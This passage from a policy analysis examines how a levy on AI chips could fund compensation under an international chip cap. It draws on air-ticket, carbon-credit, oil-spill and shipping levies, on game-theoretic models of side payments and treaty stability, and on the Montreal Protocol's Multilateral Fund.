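The founders intended this share to finance the Fund completely, according to Scaling Community of Practice's *Mainstreaming Scaling*. Collection never failed, but the credits lost nearly all their value. The Fund had sold just under 10 million of them when the market collapsed after May 2011. The Adaptation Fund reports that its sales brought in $1.33 million in 2016, against a fundraising target of $80 million a year. Governments filled the gap with voluntary contributions, on which the Fund came to depend.

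In its own account of the collapse, the small number of countries in Kyoto's trading scheme, the 2008 financial crisis and slow growth in Europe left too many credits on the market. In other words, the limits on emissions were too loose to keep credits scarce.

The new carbon market under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that followed Kyoto, is due to give the Fund a larger share, 5 percent, according to Climate Funds Update's *Adaptation Fund*. But the agreement's rules only encourage countries that trade emission cuts directly with each other to contribute, and do not require it.

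A chip agreement could copy the method by holding back 2 percent of permits for a common fund. In the running example that would be 60,000 permits, worth $3 billion a year at $50,000 each. If demand weakened and every buyer would pay $40,000 less for a chip, a permit would be worth $10,000 and the fund would receive $600 million. Buyers would then lose less from the cap and so need less compensation, but inspecting the factories would cost as much as before.

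### Oil imports

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay people who lose money when a tanker spills oil. The shipowner's insurer pays first, up to a limit. The main fund covers losses beyond that, up to a total of about $280 million per spill. States that want more protection can join a supplementary fund that raises the total to about $1 billion.

The money comes from companies in member states that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. Each contributes in proportion to the amount it receives. Its government reports the tonnage, and the secretariat bills the company. National treasuries don't handle the money unless a government has chosen to pay its companies' share. The secretariat asks only for what it expects to need, so in a year with few claims a company may owe only a small amount for administration.

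This arrangement has lasted since 1978, and about 120 states belong to it. The funds have paid out more than £700 million for more than 150 spills, or around £15 million a year, which is on the order of a penny for each tonne of oil. But when the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the damage far exceeded the ceiling at the time, and claimants initially received only 15 percent of their agreed losses.

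States join because the funds cover spills only in members' waters. A government that wants protection for its fishermen and hotel owners has to let the secretariat bill its oil companies. Some governments neglect to report their companies' tonnage, but the funds can withhold compensation owed to those governments. Member states oversee the spending through an assembly, though they have less to argue about than the board of an aid fund because the treaty sets out which losses qualify.

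### Ships' emissions

The charge that most resembles a chip levy is part of the Net-Zero Framework for shipping, and it has not raised any money yet. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved the framework in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. The framework would limit the greenhouse gases that large ships emit per unit of energy they use, and tighten the limits every year.

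The framework has two limits, a loose "base target" and a stricter "direct compliance target". A ship that misses either must buy "remedial units". These cost $380 for each tonne of emissions above the loose limit and $100 for each tonne between the two. For 2028, the first year, the loose limit was 4 percent below the 2008 level and the strict one was 17 percent below it.

A ship that still emits at the 2008 level and produces 100 tonnes of greenhouse gases would pay $380 a tonne on 4 tonnes and $100 a tonne on another 13, or $2,820 in all. That averages $28 a tonne, far less than the flat charge of $150 on every tonne that Pacific island states had asked for. The charge would add about $106 to the cost of a tonne of fuel oil, or about 12 percent at the Singapore price of $863 given in Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026).

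Ships would have paid this directly into a new Net-Zero Fund, bypassing national treasuries. Estimates in 2025 put the revenue at $10 billion to $15 billion a year, at least 30 times the annual budget of the Multilateral Fund, which relies on government contributions. The money was to reward ships that used clean fuels and help developing countries cut their shipping emissions, but the IMO's members had put off most of the spending rules.

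No single state could veto the framework. Adoption needed two-thirds of the votes, and the framework would then have taken effect unless a third of the treaty's members, or members with half of the world's shipping tonnage, objected. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge. In October 2025 Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49.

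States did not reach a compromise during the year. When a working group met in November 2026, most states that spoke still wanted a central fund, but support had grown for paying money directly to projects (Ship & Bunker, *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*, 2026). Several delegations argued that the IMO's treaty on air pollution from ships could not require contributions at all (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026).

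The IMO's environment committee was due to vote on 4 December 2026, but it continued its ordinary meeting and deferred adoption for a second time. Most countries still supported the two limits and the fund, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to carry out. According to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026), he also said that talks in April 2027 would deal with a new text and not return to the framework. A charge could now start in 2029 at the earliest, and 2030 would be the first year ships had to comply.

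MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the United States rejects any global carbon levy and has proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as a clean fuel. Saudi Arabia wants to let shipowners invest in projects that cut emissions instead of paying into a fund.

*Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (Carbon Brief, 2026) reports that the outline the committee approved for the new text includes a version of the Saudi idea. The outline also replaces the two limits with a single one that would split in two at some unspecified date, and it leaves the targets open. Under the "invest compliance option", a company that owed $1 million might put the money into a fuel terminal and keep the profits. This would keep the money in shipping, and it might win over states that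 distrust a large international fund. But a delegate close to the talks told Carbon Brief that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work", and expected companies to choose profitable projects, which would leave small islands until last. The delegate is probably right. The option is hardly a levy, since companies would invest the money for their own profit, and it would give a common fund nothing to distribute.

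The island states had already accepted the framework as a compromise. Tonga has expressed "fundamental concern" about the new text and fears that it only postpones the main disputes to the next session. Simon Kofe, a minister from Tuvalu, said his country might press its case elsewhere, including at the International Court of Justice. A favourable ruling would not set up a fund, though it might embarrass the opponents.

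Shipowners did not block the charge, and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents them, was disappointed by the delay. The European Union already charges ships for emissions, and owners would prefer one global rule to several overlapping ones.

### Would a chip levy do better?

The table compares the size of these charges with the middle estimate for a chip levy.

| Charge on | Size | Money a year |
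|---|---|---|
| Air tickets in France | €1 for most passengers at first | €162–175 million in the early years |
| Carbon credits | 2% of credits | $1.33 million in 2016 |
| Oil imports | About a penny a tonne | About £15 million |
| Ships' emissions | About 12% of the price of fuel | $10–15 billion expected, none raised |
| AI chips | About a quarter of what buyers spend | $93 billion estimated |

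The three charges that governments put into effect were small, and the only large one, on shipping, has not started. Four cases can't establish a rule, and the shipping charge had a particular problem because it was designed to cut ships' oil use and some of the largest oil producers had a say in it. Still, a chip levy would be far larger than any of the four and would fall mainly on a few companies that could afford to fight it.

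A much smaller levy of 1 percent would still raise $4.3 billion a year, about as much as Unitaid received from all its donors between 2006 and 2024. This is based on the middle estimate that buyers would spend $430 billion a year on capped chips, assuming no leakage. The levy would cover less than 1 percent of what buyers and chip makers would lose from the cap, so it could not pay for serious compensation.

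Chip makers would also get less for their money than oil companies do. Oil importers pay for cover against a particular kind of accident, and countries outside the scheme don't get that cover. But a chip maker would benefit from a safer world whether or not it paid, so the agreement would have to offer something it could withhold, such as the right to sell in member countries. Shipowners' support for a global rule suggests that the agreement could also promise to replace national charges on the same chips with the levy.

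Collecting a chip levy would be easier than getting the governments that host the factories to agree to one. Climate Policy Initiative's *Solidarity Levies* (2026) notes that coalitions of willing governments can introduce some levies domestically, including those on air tickets. France could tax air tickets almost alone, since a passenger leaving Paris can't easily leave from somewhere else. For chips, a coalition without the United States might consist of South Korea and the Netherlands, taxing exports of memory and lithography machines. American chip designers would bear part of that tax, because companies that depend on each other share the burden. Washington has threatened sanctions over a 12 percent rise in the cost of ships' fuel, so it would probably oppose a tax on Nvidia's profits too.

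The United States has stayed out of all four schemes. It has no ticket levy for Unitaid, it never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and it pays for oil spills from its own fund, financed by a tax on each barrel of oil. That fund suggests the country will earmark a tax if it controls both the collection and the spending. A chip levy that the United States collected itself, with part of the proceeds going to an international fund, might therefore be easier to negotiate than one collected by an international body. But Congress could later end the earmark and keep the tax, as the French parliament did.

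The Trump administration rejects both the shipping charge and the climate policy behind it, so its opposition is not conclusive evidence of how the United States would respond to a chip levy. A government that had agreed to cap chips would already have accepted the levy's purpose. The United States also has a tariff on chips bound for China, so it is more likely to object to sharing the money than to collecting it.

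## Can side payments hold a treaty together in theory?

A fund with enough money could pay states to join the cap and stay in it. But a state outside the cap would get much of the cap's safety benefit without giving up any chips. Economists call this free-riding and have studied it mostly in pollution treaties, where a state gets cleaner air whether or not it has signed. The models below come from that work and none deals with AI, so applying them to chips is an extension.

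### Why a state refuses a deal that would benefit everyone

Suppose joining an agreement would cost one state $5 billion a year and bring it $3 billion, while four other states would each gain $2 billion. Together, the five states would gain $11 billion for a cost of $5 billion, a net gain of $6 billion a year. But the first state would lose $2 billion a year by joining, so it refuses.

The other four can change the fifth state's mind with a side payment. Any total between 2 and 8 leaves all five better off. If each of the four pays 1, the fifth receives 4 and ends up 2 ahead, while each payer ends up 1 ahead.

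Yet each of the four would prefer the other three to pay. If those three gave 1.33 each, they would still raise 4, and the fourth would gain 2 instead of 1. But if three of the four refuse to pay, the deal fails, because the last one would have to pay more than 2 for a gain of 2.

Within a country, a court could hold the four to a contract. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that no third party can effectively enforce agreements between states. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members keep to it out of their own interest. Barrett considers dividing the gains an easier part of a negotiation than getting states to take part and keep taking part.

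### Two tests of stability

Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, call the group of states that sign a coalition. The coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. When all states are alike, let M(k) be what each member gets in a coalition of k states, and O(k) what each outsider gets. The two tests are then

M(k) ≥ O(k − 1) and O(k) ≥ M(k + 1).

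To see how the tests work, suppose all five states are alike. Each can take an action, such as closing a chip factory, that costs it 5 and brings a benefit of 3 to itself and 2 to each of the others. Coalition members decide together and act only if the coalition as a whole gains.

| States that act | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | – |

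Two states gain nothing by acting together, so they don't act. Three do gain, and a coalition of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would stop acting and the leaver's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. If an outsider joined, its payoff would fall from 6 to 4, so it stays out. For the same reason, a member of a coalition of four would leave if the other three kept acting. Three states therefore act and two free-ride, for a total payoff of 18, compared with 30 if all five acted.

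Carraro and Siniscalco report that stable coalitions usually form in such models but are usually small. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar conclusion from two models, one of them a repeated game. He found that when many countries share a resource, an agreement can achieve little more than they would have achieved without one. Barrett later added that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because only a severe penalty would then deter free-riding, and severe penalties hurt the states that impose them.

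### Why the payers have to be committed

The three members in the example could try to pay a fourth to join. It gets 6 outside the treaty and would get 4 inside, so it will join for a little over 2. Its joining would raise each original member's payoff from 2 to 4. If the three split the payment equally, each ends up with about 3.3.

But now each of the three would do better to leave, because the other three members of the coalition would still find it worthwhile to act and the leaver would get 6. No other division of the money would keep all four in, because each would need 6, or 24 in total, and a coalition of four has only 16 to share.

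If the first three states have bound themselves to stay, however, they can pay both outsiders to join. Each outsider would get 6 as a member and 8 by staying out while the other four act, so it needs 2 more to join. The three pay 4 in total and keep about 4.7 each, more than twice what they had. Carraro and Siniscalco are best known for this result, from *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993). Payments financed by the members' own gains can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment. In their later paper, they note that this condition is weaker when states differ.

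*Modesty pays* (Finus 2004) objects that this result follows almost trivially from the assumption, because if states could bind themselves to cooperate, there would be little free-riding to explain. It also notes that states had fallen far behind on payments promised under the ozone and biodiversity treaties. France's ticket levy is another example of how weakly a government's promise binds a later parliament.

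Kapstein (2025) argues in *Side Payments in World Politics* that side payments must be credible to work. According to Princeton SPIA's *When do side payments between countries generate positive results*, he found that both sides are more likely to keep to a deal when the payment imposes little political or economic burden. That is discouraging for a fund meant to distribute tens of billions of dollars a year.

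Well-timed payments can make up for some of the missing trust. A state paid in full in advance can take the money and leave, while one that has to wait may never be paid. *Financial Transfers*, a working paper from the research institute Motu, finds that when payers can't commit in advance, cooperation has the widest scope if the money arrives after a state has committed its investments but before it has cut its emissions. For chips, that might mean paying a state once it has irreversibly converted a factory to other products, rather than after years of lower output.

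### When some states care more than others

Payments are more promising when states differ, as Barrett argued in *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001). Suppose ten states can each act at a cost of 5. Two are worried about AI and each gain 4 whenever any state acts. The other eight are indifferent and gain nothing.

A worried state won't act alone, because it would gain 4 from an action that costs it 5. But the two worried states together gain 8 from each state that acts, so they are better off acting themselves and paying each of the other eight a little over 5 to act. Each worried state then gains 40, spends 5 on its own action and about 20 on payments, and ends up about 15 ahead. If either left, the other would stop paying and both would gain nothing, so both stay. The indifferent states also stay, because they don't benefit from other states' action and so need only a payment that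 covers their own costs.

Adding a third worried state weakens the agreement. If one of the eight became worried too, it could leave and rely on the first two to keep paying the rest. It would get 36 by leaving, compared with about 23 by staying and paying its share.

*Can international environmental cooperation be bought?* (Fuentes-Albero and Rubio, 2010) solves a fuller model that supports this reasoning. Payments can buy more cooperation the more states differ in how much pollution harms them. If states differ only in the cost of cutting pollution, the difference has little effect. But *A comment on "International Cooperation for Sale"* (Fujita, 2006) finds that Barrett's solution requires a condition that usually does not hold, so Barrett's paper is weak support for expecting a large coalition.

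Even where payments work, they leave an enforcement problem. In Barrett's account of the Montreal Protocol, payments turned the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions into one of getting them to pay for cuts in poor countries. With chips, governments do seem to differ widely in how dangerous they think AI is. But because President Trump has rejected a slowdown, the United States would probably be among the states asking for payment, and the worried states would have to be rich enough to pay.

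### What happens after a defection

Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens are much more optimistic. In Chander and Tulkens (1997), *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, they proposed a set of payments under which no state, and no group of states, could do better by leaving. In simplified form, let c be a state's cost of complying and b its benefit from the agreement, and let C and B be the totals for all states. The state receives

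T = c − (b/B) × C,

or pays if T is negative. In other words, the agreement refunds each state's costs and then divides the total bill in proportion to benefits.

In the first example, the total cost is 5 and the total benefit is 11. The state that joins receives a benefit of 3, so its share of the cost is 3/11 of 5, or 1.36. It bears the full cost of 5, so the other states pay it the remaining 3.64. Each of them pays 0.91 and is still 1.09 better off than with no agreement.

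The proof assumes that all states know one another's costs and benefits. It also requires either that harm rises roughly in proportion to the amount of pollution or that pollution harms the states to a similar degree. The most disputed assumption is that when a group leaves, the remaining states all stop cooperating and each acts in its own interest. Carraro and Siniscalco assume instead that the remaining members stay together.

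Suppose five identical states each get 6 if all five act. A state that leaves gets 8 if the other four carry on, and nothing if they break up. So with the same payoffs, the full coalition is stable if the others are assumed to break up and unstable if they are assumed to carry on.

Barrett doubts that the remaining states would really stop cooperating. In the example, the four states left behind get 4 each if they continue and nothing if they stop, so stopping would punish them too. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, adds that a theory with such a strong implicit punishment does little to explain why real environmental treaties have struggled.

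Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, reply that tolerating a defection makes sense only when the state that leaves is unimportant. If it has a lot to cut or pays a large share of the cost, the others do better to deter it from leaving by threatening to break up the agreement. They rely on Chander's (2003) argument in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* that states consider where a chain of departures and mergers will end, not just the immediate gain.

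For a chip cap, both sides could be right about different states. If a country with a few data centres left, the others would almost certainly carry on. If the United States left, or Taiwan's factories exceeded their quota, the cap might no longer be worth the sacrifice. Negotiators could remove the doubt by writing a break-up clause into the treaty, for example one under which all quotas lapse if a major producing state withdraws. Carraro and Siniscalco mention the Maastricht treaty, which created the European Union, as an agreement that made unanimity a condition. A break-up clause would deter a producer that valued the cap from leaving, but a producer that didn't value it could end the agreement for everyone.

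### A fund that depends on the cap

A levy on the scarcity rent reduces free-riding among payers, because no government has to find the money in its own budget and so none can wait for the others to pay. But the few states with chip factories would be tempted to keep the levy they collect, or to leave the treaty and make more chips. The extra chips would lower the scarcity rent that supplies the whole fund, whereas a donor that withdrew would take away only its own contribution.

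In the running example, a cap of 3 million chips gives a price of $70,000 and a rent of $50,000 per chip, for a total rent of $150 billion a year. Suppose three producing states make 1 million chips each and, in the most generous case, the fund splits all its money equally among them, giving each $50 billion.

Now suppose one of them leaves while the other two keep to their quotas. If the leaver makes y hundred thousand chips, the price in thousands of dollars is 100 − 20 − y. After production costs of $20,000 a chip, its profit is y(60 − y), which is largest when y is 30. So it makes 3 million chips instead of 1 million. World output rises to 5 million, the price falls to $50,000, and the leaver earns $90 billion. The fund can collect only $30,000 on each of the other 2 million chips, so its income drops from $150 billion to $60 billion.

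A fund that matched $90 billion for each of the three states would need $270 billion. As with the identical states, there isn't enough money to make staying more profitable than leaving for all three at once. The state will stay only if it thinks 2 million extra chips would cause it more than $40 billion of harm a year, or if it expects the others to respond.

The two loyal states might well respond to the defection. If they keep their quotas, they earn $30 billion each. If they give them up too, and each of the three states chooses its own most profitable output, each will make 2 million chips, sell them at $40,000 apiece and earn $40 billion. On money alone, the two would rather break up the agreement. A state that foresees this compares $40 billion with the $50 billion it already gets, and stays. Chander and Tulkens's assumption is believable in this case.

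It is less believable if factories would compete until the price fell to $20,000. A break-up would then leave all three states with nothing, and the two loyal ones would prefer to keep their $30 billion. Governments that joined because they feared AI might also be unwilling to allow another million chips, even for $10 billion per government.

The $90 billion also overstates what a real defector could earn, at least at first. No producing state could triple its output quickly, and a defector would still need machines, memory or designs from states that remained in the treaty.

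### Why a higher rent cuts both ways

A tighter cap raises the rent on each chip, so making chips outside the cap becomes more profitable. The table repeats the calculation for other caps, again with three equal producing states. The last two columns assume that one state leaves and the other two keep to their quotas.

| Cap | Rent per chip | Fund's income | One producer's third | Leaver earns | Fund's income after it leaves |
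|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $30,000 | $150 billion | $50 billion | $54 billion | $78 billion |
| 4 million | $40,000 | $160 billion | $53 billion | $71 billion | $71 billion |
| 3 million | $50,000 | $150 billion | $50 billion | $90 billion | $60 billion |
| 2 million | $60,000 | $120 billion | $40 billion | $111 billion | $44 billion |

Caps of 5 million and 3 million chips raise the same amount of money, but the gain from leaving is $4 billion under the looser cap and $40 billion under the tighter one. Below 4 million, each further cut leaves the fund with less money while increasing the gain from leaving. A small undeclared factory also gains more under the tighter cap, earning about $50,000 on each chip it sells instead of $30,000. This is close to Barrett's point that cooperation is hardest when it matters most.

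One defection can also lead to others. Suppose a non-producing state receives 2 percent of the fund, and staying in the agreement costs it $2 billion a year more than the added safety is worth to it. With the cap at 3 million chips, it receives $3 billion and stays. After a large producer leaves, its payment falls to $1.2 billion, so it leaves too. Payments from donors' budgets would not shrink this way, because they don't depend on chip prices.

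A reserve would slow the process. If the fund paid out $100 billion and saved $50 billion each year, two years of savings would cover the annual $40 billion shortfall after such a defection for two and a half years. That might be long enough to bring the producer back. But building the reserve would reduce payments in ordinary years, when the money could make staying more attractive.

### States that exaggerate their losses

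All these calculations use true costs and benefits, but each state may be the only one that knows its own. In the first example, the state that joins has a true cost of 5 and needs a payment of at least 2. If it claims a cost of 10, it can ask for 7, and the other four will still agree because they gain 8. If it claims 12 and asks for 9, they will refuse, and everyone loses a deal worth 6.

The payers have the opposite incentive, to understate what they gain. Under the Chander-Tulkens formula, a state that gains 2 but reports only 1 cuts its payment from 0.91 to 0.50. If each of the four payers reports only 0.4, the reported benefits add up to 4.6, less than the cost of 5, and the agreement no longer looks worth making. Chander and Tulkens concede in their 2006 paper that their solution is vulnerable to this. A state that understates the harm it suffers pays less and also makes the whole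 agreement less ambitious.

A country's loss from a chip cap would be hard to check, because it depends on how many chips the country would have bought without the cap and what it would have done with them. A government could point to its plans for data centres, and nobody could show that it would never have built them. Producing states could exaggerate too, by threatening to leave the treaty when they had no intention of doing so.

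If the rent fixes the size of the fund, a country that exaggerates its losses takes money from other claimants, not from donors. In the running example, buyers lose $275 billion a year under the cap. Suppose ten equal countries each lose $27.5 billion and divide the $150 billion fund in proportion to their claims. If they all claim honestly, each gets $15 billion. If one country doubles its claim, it gets about $27 billion and the other nine get less than $14 billion each. If all ten double their claims, each gets $15 billion again, and the fund cannot use the claims to measure losses.

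The fund could ignore claims and pay according to something it can measure, such as the number of chips a country bought before negotiations began. That would favor countries that already had many chips and give little to those about to start building. If governments expected the rule, they would rush to buy chips to raise their share. Paying by population would be almost impossible to manipulate, but much of the money would go to countries that had lost very little.

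## What did the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund buy?

Since 1991 the Multilateral Fund has paid developing countries to obey the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, which makes it the longest real test of whether side payments can hold a treaty together. It reduces the problem of exaggerated losses by paying only for costs that its staff can check. It is harder to tell whether the money made states join, because non-members also faced a trade ban and developing countries got extra time to comply.

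### The bargain of 1990

The original 1987 treaty let a developing country delay each cut by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. It also promised help with new technology but named no amount. India and China refused to join. They used little at the time, but they had more than a third of the world's people, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010). *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) cites a forecast that the two countries would account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008.

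Both governments argued that rich countries, which used 88 percent of the CFCs, had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. At a conference in London in 1989, China's environment commissioner proposed a fund financed entirely by industrialised countries. India was warier because its officials worried about depending on replacement chemicals that only foreign companies could make. Critics at home called the treaty "green imperialism". Two-thirds of the Indian businesses that used ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal, and the government did not know how to find them all.

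The treaty's members met in London again in June 1990 and agreed to set up a fund for an initial three years. Kelly (2004), in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, an evaluation for the World Bank, writes that India and China would ratify only if the members committed themselves to raising it from $160 million to $240 million. Some donors attached the opposite condition. Margaret Thatcher offered at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if the other major consumers joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme.)

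Pfluger writes that China and India both signed that month, but the official report records only that their delegates promised to recommend the new text to their governments. According to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, China announced a year later that it would join, and the members raised the fund to $200 million at the same meeting. India followed in 1992. If the last $40 million was for India, donors had in effect set a price of $40 million over three years for each country to join, though both later received much more.

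### How the fund pays

Rich members contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. Some delegates in London had wanted to base contributions on each country's use of the chemicals in 1986, which would have been closer to making polluters pay.

An Executive Committee of seven donors and seven recipients decides how to spend the fund's money. If it can't reach consensus, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members and a majority within each group, so neither group can outvote the other. Pfluger argues that this gave developing countries a real say and protected them from financial control by the donors. The fund's terms also treated the money as compensation for a problem that developing countries had not started, and Pfluger thinks this made the money easier for their governments to defend at home.

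A country that wants a grant first draws up a national plan with one of the fund's four agencies: the World Bank, UNEP, UNDP or UNIDO. The agency then proposes projects, and the fund's secretariat in Montreal reviews them before the committee decides. The committee was strict from early on, and at its third meeting it rejected every agency's work programme because the programmes overlapped and were confusing.

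The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", with the aim of leaving a company no better or worse off than before. If a refrigerator factory has to spend $1 million on machines that work with a new refrigerant, and the machines then save it $200,000 in running costs, its incremental cost is $800,000. The committee also limits what it will pay in each industry to eliminate a given amount of a chemical, so a factory gains little by inflating its estimate.

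A country's estimate of its compliance costs can differ widely from what the committee agrees to pay. About ten years after the treaty, *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, by the Indian research group Development Alternatives, put the net cost of India's national plan at around $1.6 billion. By then, the fund had approved about $24 million for India over four years. Some of that gap was due to timing, since India had many years left before its deadline.

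The largest deals paid countries to stop making CFCs. China had become the world's biggest producer after rich countries stopped in 1996. The committee awarded it $150 million to close all its CFC factories over 11 years, eliminating 45,000 tonnes, and approved $82 million for India to eliminate 22,000 tonnes. These tonnages are probably annual output, since Development Alternatives put India's CFC production at just under 20,000 tonnes a year. If so, China received about $3,300 for each tonne of yearly output and India about $3,700. At the 1990 American price of 70 cents a pound before tax, each payment equalled a little over two years' sales.

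Paying for closures gave governments a reason to build more factories first. According to DeSombre, China applied for money in 1996 to convert one plant making halons (fire-fighting chemicals) while it was building others. The treaty allowed this because developing countries could increase output until their limits began. In response, the committee demanded proof that a country's total use would fall and refused to pay for closing any plant built after August 1995.

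By the end of 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion, and the fund had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund credits its projects with eliminating about 510,000 tonnes of consumption and production, weighted by ozone damage. That works out at roughly $8,000 a tonne, more than twice the rate for closing CFC factories. One reason is that the early projects went to large factories, which were easy to find, and by 2004 much of what remained was in small workshops. Kelly reports that the World Bank, which worked mainly with large factories, achieved about 70 percent of the planned reductions with 40 percent of the money.

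### Money or the trade ban?

The treaty forbids members to trade ozone-depleting chemicals, or products containing them, with countries outside it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers this ban the main reason countries joined and obeyed. Members never had to impose the ban. The threat was believable because a ban would also have protected their own companies from competitors in countries without limits. Barrett also credits the fund as a positive incentive for poor countries, but gives the ban more weight. Duncan Brack's book on the trade rules also concluded that they did much to attract members, according to its publisher, Routledge (1996).

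DeSombre gives the fund more credit. A country that bought its CFCs abroad had to join or risk losing its supply. But China and India made their own, and if they had stayed out, they could have supplied other non-members, which would have weakened the trade ban. Both countries refused to sign the 1987 text even though it already contained the ban.

The attendance list for the June 1990 meeting supports both of them. More than 20 developing countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and Thailand, were already members before the fund had paid anyone. Some may have expected money, since negotiations over the fund had begun the year before, but the ban and the ten-year delay probably explain why most of them joined. Another 17 countries joined in the following year, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

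India and China refused to join the treaty without the fund and joined once donors had promised it, which suggests that the fund helped persuade them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each new member closed another market to the countries outside, so staying out was becoming more costly anyway. The London meeting also strengthened the treaty's promise to share technology, which India wanted at least as much as the money.

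A better clue comes from Chinese companies, which Pfluger discusses using research by Jimin Zhao and Leonard Ortolano. Refrigerator makers exported a lot and had to give up CFCs to keep selling in member countries. Foam makers sold mostly at home, so they had no such reason to switch, and did so because of the fund's grants. The ban and the grants seem to have worked on different companies. Pfluger concludes that the payments were the main reason both governments ratified, but that the threat of sanctions was also needed. That fits Barrett's 2003 book, which argued that payments will probably work only alongside a penalty.

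Statistics have not settled what the Fund's grants achieved. Ghani (2007), in *The Montreal Protocol*, found that developing countries that had ratified imported more halons than those that had not. Members kept the right to trade with one another, and developing countries' limits on halons were still years away when many of them joined, so the result partly reflects what membership was worth to a buyer. It does not measure the effect of the grants. Isolating that effect would require a group of developing members that could not get grants, and there were very few.

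The ten-year delay was not enough on its own, since India and China turned it down. It could also have offset much of the treaty's reduction in CFC use. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil during the delay would add CFC use equal to world production in 1986, even if all four countries followed the rules.

Substitutes are the main reason the fund was so cheap, though they were less ready in 1987 than people often assume. DeSombre points out that Du Pont had stopped looking for them around 1980 and started again only in 1986, when an international agreement looked likely. Many then cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. The treaty guaranteed a market for their makers, which were largely the same companies that had made CFCs. American producers also supported international limits because they expected strict laws at home and wanted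 foreign competitors to face the same rules. Once the fund existed, much of its money went on equipment, chemicals and advice from companies in donor countries.

Some economists argue that the richest countries would have cut CFCs without enforcement, because the benefits to them exceeded the costs. That may be right about the United States, but it doesn't explain why India or China cut theirs, since both gave economic growth a much higher priority than protecting the ozone layer.

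Most likely, the ban brought in most of the countries that imported their chemicals, and the fund the two producers that could have made the ban useless. The fund also paid for changes that the ban would not have forced, in businesses that sold only at home. $4.5 billion over 35 years seems a very good price for these results.

### The 2026 shortfall

The fund now spends much of its money on reducing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the treaty's members agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce them. In November 2026 the members met in Kigali again to decide the fund's budget for 2027 to 2029. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that an expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion.

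The Ozone Secretariat reports that the members settled on $695 million. Only $360 million of that is new, with the other $335 million carried over from earlier years.

| Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993, as promised to India and China | $240 million | $80 million |
| Contributions, early 1999 to mid-2007 | about $1.4 billion | about $170 million |
| 2024–2026 budget | $965 million | $322 million |
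| 2027–2029, expert panel's estimate | $1.23–1.69 billion | $410–564 million |
| 2027–2029, agreed | $695 million | $232 million |
| of which new money | $360 million | $120 million |

The second row is the difference between the totals DeSombre and Barrett give of donor payments by each date. The new budget is 28 percent smaller than the last one and covers between 41 and 57 percent of the estimated need. American consumer prices have more than doubled since the early 1990s, so the $360 million of new money will buy less than the original $240 million did.

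One explanation is tight budgets in donor countries, which people at the talks had worried about beforehand. But donors could also point to money the fund had not yet used. Its approvals had averaged about $130 million a year since 1991, and even the panel's lower figure would have required it to spend three times as fast. Work on HFCs has started slowly. The fund has approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). All its HFC work over ten years totals $295.6 million, according to the Multilateral Fund's *US$295.6 million. Five bridges. One decade of turning commitments into cooling*.

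The shortfall has not yet caused a compliance crisis. Almost all members have met their first HFC targets, and world production and consumption fell in 2024. But the harder cuts are still to come, and the panel expects developing countries to need another $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in 2030 to 2032. Governments could again threaten to delay cuts, as Malaysia did in 1999 when it warned during negotiations over an earlier budget that it would have to postpone its CFC phase-out unless more money arrived.

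### Why chips would cost more

The fund paid companies to do the same job with a different chemical. People did not care which chemical their refrigerator used as long as it stayed cold, and an engineer could check the cost of converting the factory. A country that gets fewer AI chips under a cap has no substitute to convert to, so there is no conversion cost to check. Paying incremental costs might still work for chip factories, because the cost of switching a production line from AI chips to phone chips can be measured.

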